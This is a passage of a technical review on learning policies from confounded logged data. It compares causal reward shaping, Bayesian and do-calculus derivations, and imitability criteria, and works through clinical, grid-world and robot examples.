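The third result is correct when there is no shift, because equal frequencies then mean equal rewards. With a shift, it can be false. Suppose half of the logged patients were treatable, and the expert treated and cured exactly those. Among new patients, half are young and treatable, a quarter are old and treatable, and a quarter are untreatable. An imitator that treats only the young matches the log, because it treats and cures half of its patients, but it leaves untreated the old patients it could have cured. The result still holds if the expert would do equally well with both populations.

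Access to rewards solves the main problem, because the learner can find out which drug works. The expert's data then serve only as guidance. The learner maximises

average reward − λ · (difference between its behaviour and the reweighted expert data)

where λ sets how strongly the data guide it. The algorithm tries many random weightings of the recorded episodes and uses the one closest to the learner's current behaviour. Some weighting of a large enough log matches the new mix of contexts, so the penalty can be zero for the best policy and does not pull the learner away from it.

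Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that one version converges, using a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error can therefore take 16 times as many samples. They leave open whether the expert's data speed up learning.

Their experiments suggest that expert data can help. In four simulated care tasks, a robot had to feed, dress, bathe or give a drink to patients who differed in size, disability and preferences. The same algorithm learned better policies with expert data than without, even when it did not correct for the shift, and the correction often improved them further. Learning without rewards was risky in a simulated recommender system with 100 expert episodes. An imitator reached the best possible score when the users had not changed, but its score fell as they changed more. When the distribution of users was reversed, its policy was catastrophic,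 even though it matched the expert data well.

### Using a confounded log to guide exploration

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use the log only to suggest where a learner should explore. Reward shaping adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here the potential φ(s) is an estimate of how promising state s is. Over an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states, and the last is set to zero. The best policy is therefore the same with or without shaping, although a bad potential can slow learning.

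A natural choice for φ is the value of each state under the best policy, but a confounded log can give a misleading estimate of it. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps. When it is unsteady, it must choose the right step size to regain its balance. The demonstrators can sense the right size, but the learner can't. A competent demonstrator always recovers, so its log gives a value of 10 whether the robot starts steady or unsteady. An incompetent demonstrator's log gives about −42 for steady and −23 for unsteady, so using those values as φ would reward the learner for losing its balance.

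Li and colleagues instead set φ to an upper bound on the value, computed from the causal Bellman equation with the best possible outcomes in place of the worst. With several logs, they take the lowest bound for each state. For the robot, this gives 9.5 when steady and 9.0 when unsteady, which correctly favours balance. (They list the true values as 5.5 and 5.0, but their printed equations give 10 and 9, so 9.5 would fall just short of being an upper bound.)

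Overestimates do less harm than underestimates during exploration. When a learner visits an overrated state, the new data lower its estimate, but it may never return to an underrated one. The learner here uses a form of Q-learning with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It caps its value estimates using φ, so it can stop exploring unpromising actions sooner. For the actions that φ marks as clearly poor, the proven upper bound on regret grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

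The experiments tested the method in small grid worlds where wind can push the agent into lava. The demonstrators observed the wind, which was hidden from the learner. Some demonstrators took a risky route only when the air was still, which made that route look safe in the log. The table shows the share of states in which the learned policy was optimal, averaged over three runs. Learners had 100,000 steps in the empty world and 20,000 in the others.

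| Method | Empty world | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the causal bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Shaping with the average value in the logs | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Shaping with the highest value in the logs | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Q-learning with exploration bonuses, no log | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

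Comparing against the bottom row overstates how much the log helps. Li and colleagues say they expected the learner in that row to do badly, because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates that are far too high, while most rewards in these worlds are negative. A fairer test would give the improved learner a potential that contains no information from the log. The comparison with the other shaping methods is better evidence. Correcting for confounding clearly helped in the worlds with lava, but made almost no difference in the empty world, where knowing the wind mattered less.

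### From grid worlds to simulated robots

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the method to robots with continuous movements. Because any exact movement has zero probability, the program uses a probability density instead. It also searches for the best state nearby rather than the best state anywhere, and averages over logged actions where the equation takes a maximum. With these approximations, the potential is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, but shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged.

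The experiments covered 18 settings across six simulated tasks. In each setting, the learner lacked one or more sensor readings that the demonstrators had. Training took 1 million steps for the walking robots and 3 million for a robotic hand. Scores are relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control, which was trained without the log or the missing readings.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
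|---|---|---|
| SAC without the log | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAC shaped with the causal bound | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| SAC shaped with values from conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SAC with a memory, without the log | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Shaping with uncorrected values was worse than ignoring the log, as in the pooled clinic. Shaping with the causal bound usually helped, with a median gain of 9%. The mean gain was 29%, but about half of that came from one setting in which the score almost quadrupled. In another setting, a one-legged robot called Hopper could not sense the angle of its thigh. Shaping raised its score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,300 for a robot with every sensor. But for a four-legged robot that lacked one rotation reading, shaping lowered the score from 3,750 to 2,963.

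Giving the learner a memory sometimes helped far more than giving it the log. When Hopper lacked four readings of how fast its body and joints were rotating, SAC scored 372 with neither a memory nor the log, 1,442 with shaping from the log, and 3,468 with a memory but no log. A learner with a memory can work out those speeds from successive positions. But on the more complex robots, it often failed to find a useful policy in the same number of steps.

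## The assumptions of Bayesian and graph-based methods compared

Most of the remedies described so far start from either a probability model of the hidden variable or a causal graph. Researchers have long argued about whether causal questions need a graph. Judea Pearl holds that nobody can answer them in purely statistical terms. The statistician Andrew Gelman is baffled that Pearl wraps statistical problems in causal structure, as Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) report in *Position*. For an imitator, the two approaches lead to the same policy, and deriving it both ways shows where each approach makes its assumptions.

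### One policy, derived twice

Suppose a hidden variable u influences both an expert's action a and the observation o that follows, and a also influences o. An agent that has taken action a without seeing u needs the belief P(u | do(a), o).

The do-calculus is Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain do(a). Lattimore and Rohde (2019) give a simplified version in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*:

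- Rule 1 drops an observation that carries no further information about the outcome once the action is set.
- Rule 2 replaces do(a) with an ordinary observation of a. It applies if the action and the outcome are d-separated after we remove the arrows out of the action.
- Rule 3 drops do(a) altogether. It applies if the action and the outcome are d-separated after we remove the arrows into the action.

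In each case, d-separation is given the other variables in the expression, and for Rule 3 the action must not influence those variables. The derivation takes three lines:

P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u | do(a)) · P(o | u, do(a)), by Bayes' rule

P(u | do(a)) = P(u), by Rule 3

P(o | u, do(a)) = P(o | u, a), by Rule 2

The belief is therefore proportional to P(u) · P(o | u, a) and does not depend on the expert's action probabilities P(a | u). Averaging these probabilities over the belief gives the interventional policy. For longer episodes, Ortega and colleagues apply this step recursively and derive an expression without do(a).

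The Bayesian derivation doesn't use do(a) at any point. It uses a model with one part for the logging period and another, marked with stars, for deployment:

logging: P(u) · P(a | u) · P(o | u, a)

deployment: P(u\*) · π(a\*) · P(o\* | u\*, a\*)

Both parts share the distribution of u and the environment's response, but in deployment the agent's own rule π replaces the expert's. Ordinary conditioning on a\* and o\* gives a belief proportional to P(u\*) · π(a\*) · P(o\* | u\*, a\*). π(a\*) is the same for every u\*, so it cancels and leaves the same formula as before. The latent-variable model of Gasse and colleagues has this two-part form and labels each episode as logged or fresh.

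### Can Bayes' rule replace the do-calculus?

Lattimore and Rohde argue that causal inference becomes ordinary Bayesian inference once the analyst has modelled both the log and the intervention, and they give a general recipe for doing so. The analyst draws the causal graph for the log and gives each variable's mechanism a parameter. The analyst then draws a second copy of the graph in which the action is set from outside, and links the copies by sharing every parameter except the action's.

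They test the recipe on made-up data about two treatments and a further yes-or-no variable, Z.

| Z | Treatment | Patients | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 200 | 50 |
| 0 | B | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | A | 250 | 200 |
| 1 | B | 40 | 36 |

Treatment B does better in both groups, but treatment A does slightly better overall, by 56% to 54%. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Which treatment to choose depends on what Z is. Z might be blood pressure on arrival, which influences the choice of treatment, or blood pressure after treatment, which the treatment affects.

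| Assumption | Method | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z influences the treatment | do-calculus | 0.438 | 0.636 |
| Z influences the treatment | Bayes' rule, uniform priors | 0.439 | 0.630 |
| The treatment influences Z | do-calculus | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| The treatment influences Z | Bayes' rule, uniform priors | 0.555 | 0.539 |

The methods agree in both cases, apart from small differences due to the priors. But reversing one arrow changes the better treatment from B to A, even though the counts stay the same.

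The obvious reply is that the Bayesian model already contains the causal assumptions. Lattimore and Rohde accept this, and write that their construction represents "exactly the same assumptions" as the causal graph. The game with two boxes shows where these assumptions enter. For the expert's log, probability theory allows either way of splitting the joint distribution of the prize's location u and the opened box a:

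P(u) · P(a | u) = P(a) · P(u | a)

The deployment part of the model keeps P(u) in the original game and P(u | a) in the version where someone places the prize after the choice. Both models fit the log equally well, so choosing which factor to keep means deciding which way the arrow between u and a points.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly argue that causal notation is useful but not necessary, because it is shorthand for a joint model of an observed world and an intervened world. They trace much of the dispute to the word "statistical", which some writers reserve for associations among recorded variables.

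In one simulated example, people take more aspirin for worse headaches. In the logged data, headaches treated with twice the dose last about 55% longer, yet assigning everyone twice the dose would halve the average duration. A two-part model predicts this effect correctly because it assumes that headaches of a given severity respond to a given dose the same way no matter who chose the dose.

Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, argues that Bayesian conditioning is sufficient for causal inference, without a separate causal stage. Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, treats causal inference as a prediction problem in which the data come from one setting and the predictions are for another.

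The same issue arises in reinforcement learning. da Costa Cunha and colleagues contrast hidden confounding with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. They write that a POMDP leaves no ambiguity about causation. However, the log of a POMDP is also confounded if the person who chose the logged actions could see the hidden state. A POMDP can represent this if it has separate rules for the logged actions and the agent's actions.

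Lattimore and Rohde are right that causal inference needs no new mathematics, but it does need information beyond the distribution of the log, as Pearl argues. For someone analysing a log, the notation matters less than which assumptions each approach requires and how easily a wrong assumption goes unnoticed.

### What each approach requires and returns

| | Bayesian latent-variable model | Causal graph |
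|---|---|---|
| What the user specifies | A prior, a likelihood (the probability the model gives to the data), the form of the hidden variable and which mechanisms stay the same in deployment | Which variables directly influence which, including hidden ones, so that every missing arrow is an assumption |
| What the method returns | A probability distribution over effects or actions | A formula in recorded quantities, or a verdict that the graph allows none |
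| Data needed | Several observations that share one hidden value, or else an informative prior | None for the verdict, but the formula needs records of every combination of values it uses |
| Uncertainty in small samples | Part of the answer | Needs a separate statistical step |
| What the log can test | How well the model fits the recorded data | Independences between recorded variables that the missing arrows imply |
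| What the log can't test | The choice between models that fit equally well | Most missing arrows to or from hidden variables |
| When the log can't settle the effect | An answer that depends on the prior, often without a warning | A verdict of "not identifiable" |

*Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains that the do-calculus is sound and complete. Every formula it produces is correct for the given graph, and if its rules can't remove every do(a) from an expression, the effect is not identifiable. But this guarantee covers only assumptions that can be represented with arrows. A user can't draw "the treatment harms everyone equally" or "there are exactly two kinds of patient", although such assumptions can make an effect computable when the graph alone does not.

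A Bayesian model can use those assumptions, and it can also treat an assumption as approximately true, which Lattimore and Rohde count among its advantages. In the example of the reminder shown at random on doctors' screens, a graph either has an arrow from the reminder to recovery or does not. Without the arrow, the treatment's effect can be calculated from the reminder as −0.10, but with it the effect is not identifiable.

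A Bayesian analyst could instead judge that the reminder's direct effect on recovery is probably within one percentage point of zero. The reminder changes the treatment rate by 10 points, so an error of one point in recovery becomes an error of 10 points in the estimated effect. Even with unlimited data, the 95% interval would run from about −0.20 to 0. This interval is more useful than reporting that the effect is "not identifiable", and it shows the uncertainty that a point estimate of −0.10 would leave out.

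Graphs can make a Bayesian calculation much simpler. In the front-door problem, where a recorded mediator carries the treatment's whole effect, a direct Bayesian approach has to infer a hidden value for every patient, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of patients in the log. Lattimore and Rohde show that a small table is enough. For each level of the mediator, the table gives the joint probabilities of treatment and outcome if that level were set from outside. It has eight entries when treatment, mediator and outcome each have two values. They found this simplification by following the do-calculus result, and say it remains unclear how to find such shortcuts systematically within the Bayesian approach.

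### Matching an expert who is "not imitable"

The graph criteria for imitation can rule out matching the expert even when an agent with memory would effectively do so. Swamy and colleagues set out to reconcile those results with the practical successes of imitation learning. They measure performance by the average imitation gap, the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's. If the gap shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer, they call the learner's policy asymptotically value-equivalent to the expert's.

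This result assumes asymptotic realizability, which roughly means that some policy based on the history eventually performs as well as the expert, even though no such policy can do so at the start. This requires the learner to eventually be able to tell from past events how valuable each action is in the current context. The analysis also uses a constant H, the most reward the learner can lose from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards.

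A repeated version of the two-box game illustrates these conditions. A prize counts as 1 and a frog as 0. The expert always knows where the prize is. The learner starts with a random box and switches if it finds a frog.

| Version of the game | Average gap after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize stays in the same box | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| The prize moves at random before each round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
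| The learner never sees what was in the box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first frog ends the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first version, the context is fixed, the outcome reveals the context, and a mistake loses one prize, so H is 1. Each of the other versions breaks one of these conditions. In the version where a frog ends the game, a mistake in the first round loses every remaining prize, so H grows with the length of the game.

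The expert is not imitable even in the first version, because the prize's hidden location influences both the expert's first choice and the reward. Imitability requires the imitator's rewards to have exactly the same distribution as the expert's, so the half prize lost on average in the first round matters however long the game lasts. The distributions must also match in every model with the same graph. An arrow from the prize's location to what the learner sees does not specify how strong the influence is, so in some of these models the outcome reveals almost nothing about it.

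The policies also come from different sources. The graph criteria concern policies computed from the log, which contains no frogs if the expert never opens the wrong box. The learners that Swamy and colleagues recommend can find out what a frog means by playing or by asking the expert.

A "not imitable" result is therefore a reason to look more closely before giving up. An imitator that recommends films to the same viewer for a year might meet all three conditions, but one that drives a car on an icy road might not, because its first mistake could cause a crash.

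### A precise answer that the log does not support

The opposite problem arises when a latent-variable model gives a precise estimate of a quantity that the log doesn't determine. Suppose an analyst of the one-visit clinic believes that half of the patients respond to the treatment. Interviews suggest that doctors treat 90% of the responders and 10% of the others. The analyst also assumes that both groups recover at the same rate without treatment, and that treatment makes no difference to non-responders.

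This model has only two unknown recovery rates, and the log determines both. The untreated patients' rate of 0.35 applies to everyone except treated responders. Treated responders must recover at a rate of (0.65 − 0.1 × 0.35) / 0.9 = 0.68. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.52, compared with 0.35 for treating no one.

The estimated effect is +0.17, with a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.20 for 1,000 patients, but the true effect is −0.10. The model reproduces the log exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal a problem. More patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

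Checking the graph first would have shown that the graph alone cannot identify the treatment's effect on recovery, because responder status influences both treatment and recovery and the log omits it. The model's precision must therefore come from the added assumption that the two groups recover equally often without treatment.

In such cases, Lattimore and Rohde separate the quantities that the data can determine from those that only the prior can. In the clinic, only the prior can determine the two rates that the assumption-free intervals left unrestricted: r₁, the rate at which the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, and r₀, the rate at which the treated patients would have recovered without it. The overall recovery rate would be 0.325 + 0.5 × r₁ if everyone were treated and 0.175 + 0.5 × r₀ if no one were, so treating everyone is better only if r₀ − r₁ is less than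 0.30. The true values are r₀ = 0.75 and r₁ = 0.25, so treating no one is better.

The responder model implies that r₀ is 0.35, the same as the recovery rate of the untreated patients. It therefore assumes that the treated patients would have recovered at that same rate without treatment. A doctor who had chosen to treat the healthiest patients would reject this assumption.

### When a hidden variable is not quite fixed

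Many latent-variable methods rely on the hidden variable staying the same throughout an episode. Suppose each patient in the clinic has a usual state of health, good or bad, but is in the opposite state on a few randomly chosen visits. The doctors respond to the patient's health on the day. An analyst with unlimited visits per patient can sort the patients perfectly by their usual state and then compare treated and untreated visits within each group.

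| Share of visits in the usual state | Estimated effect of treatment |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.10 |
| 99% | −0.06 |
| 95% | +0.06 |
| 80% | +0.23 |
| 50% (no usual state) | +0.30 |

The true effect is −0.10 in every row, but a change of state on one visit in twenty is enough to make the treatment look helpful. The doctors seldom withhold treatment from a patient in good health. A usually healthy patient who goes untreated therefore has a 32% chance of being in bad health that day, compared with less than 1% for one who is treated.

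The analyst can't detect this from the log. Within each group, visits are independent, as the model with fixed health assumes, so that model fits perfectly. Slow drift in health would be easier to notice. If health had a 10% chance of changing between visits, a patient would get the treatment at both visits in 37.8% of neighbouring pairs, but in only 35.2% of pairs two visits apart. With fixed health, the two figures would be the same.

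### When the number of groups is wrong

Suppose patients are equally likely to be frail, average or robust. Doctors treat 10% of the frail patients, 50% of the average and 90% of the robust. Without treatment, these groups recover at rates of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, and treatment lowers each rate by 0.10.

An analyst who ignores the groups would estimate the treatment's effect as +0.17. An analyst who assumes two groups has to merge the average patients with one of the other groups, and would estimate −0.02 even with unlimited visits. Only a model with at least three groups can recover the true effect of −0.10.

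Long episodes reveal the mistake of assuming two patient groups when there are three, because the share of visits with treatment clusters around three values. Short episodes can hide it. With three visits per patient, a model with two equal groups, treated 83% and 17% of the time, reproduces the pattern of treatment decisions exactly. Identifying three groups from those decisions alone requires at least five visits per patient, because the model has five unknowns: two group shares and three treatment rates.

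### When an arrow is missing

A missing arrow between two recorded variables is often easy to detect. Suppose an analyst draws a graph for Lattimore and Rohde's data that doesn't connect Z and the treatment, either by an arrow or in any other way. If the graph were right, the two would be unrelated. But 64% of patients with Z = 0 got treatment B, compared with 14% of patients with Z = 1, so the graph must be wrong.

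When the missing arrow starts from a hidden variable, the log may look the same whether or not the arrow exists, as with the tail light in the highway example. A two-part Bayesian model built from the wrong graph has the same error. If the analyst instead gives the arrow a prior probability, the answer depends on that prior.

Both approaches also assume that every mechanism except the choice of action stays the same in deployment. If the clinic's nurses start caring for patients differently when the new policy begins, the recovery rates in the log may no longer apply, even if the graph and the latent-variable model were correct when the data were logged.

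### Using a graph and a fitted model together

The strengths of the two approaches suggest using the graph-based one first, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment with images of handwritten digits. They used the graph to establish that the effects they needed were identifiable, then trained neural networks to reproduce the recorded data and tried out policies in the trained model.

The first step justifies relying on the networks, because if an effect is identifiable, every model with the correct graph that reproduces the distribution of the log gives the same value for it. It then doesn't matter which of these models training finds, or whether the networks' hidden variables resemble the real ones.

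Lattimore and Rohde propose combining Bayesian and graph-based methods more closely. An existing algorithm takes a graph and a causal question and returns a formula if one exists. They speculate that an adapted version could automatically find compact Bayesian models, as they did by hand for the front-door problem. The analyst could then check identifiability and also properly account for the uncertainty in a small log.

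Experiments that compare the approaches directly would help users choose between them. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues test both the proxy adjustment described earlier and a method that infers the confounder from an agent's trajectories. They report that the latter closed 101% of the gap between a standard learner and an "oracle". But they used different tasks and baselines for the two methods, so the results don't show which works better.

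A graph check is also reliable only if the graph is correct. In the front-door example, if blood pressure did not carry all of the treatment's effect, the effect would still pass the identifiability check, and a fitted model could reproduce the log exactly while estimating the effect incorrectly.
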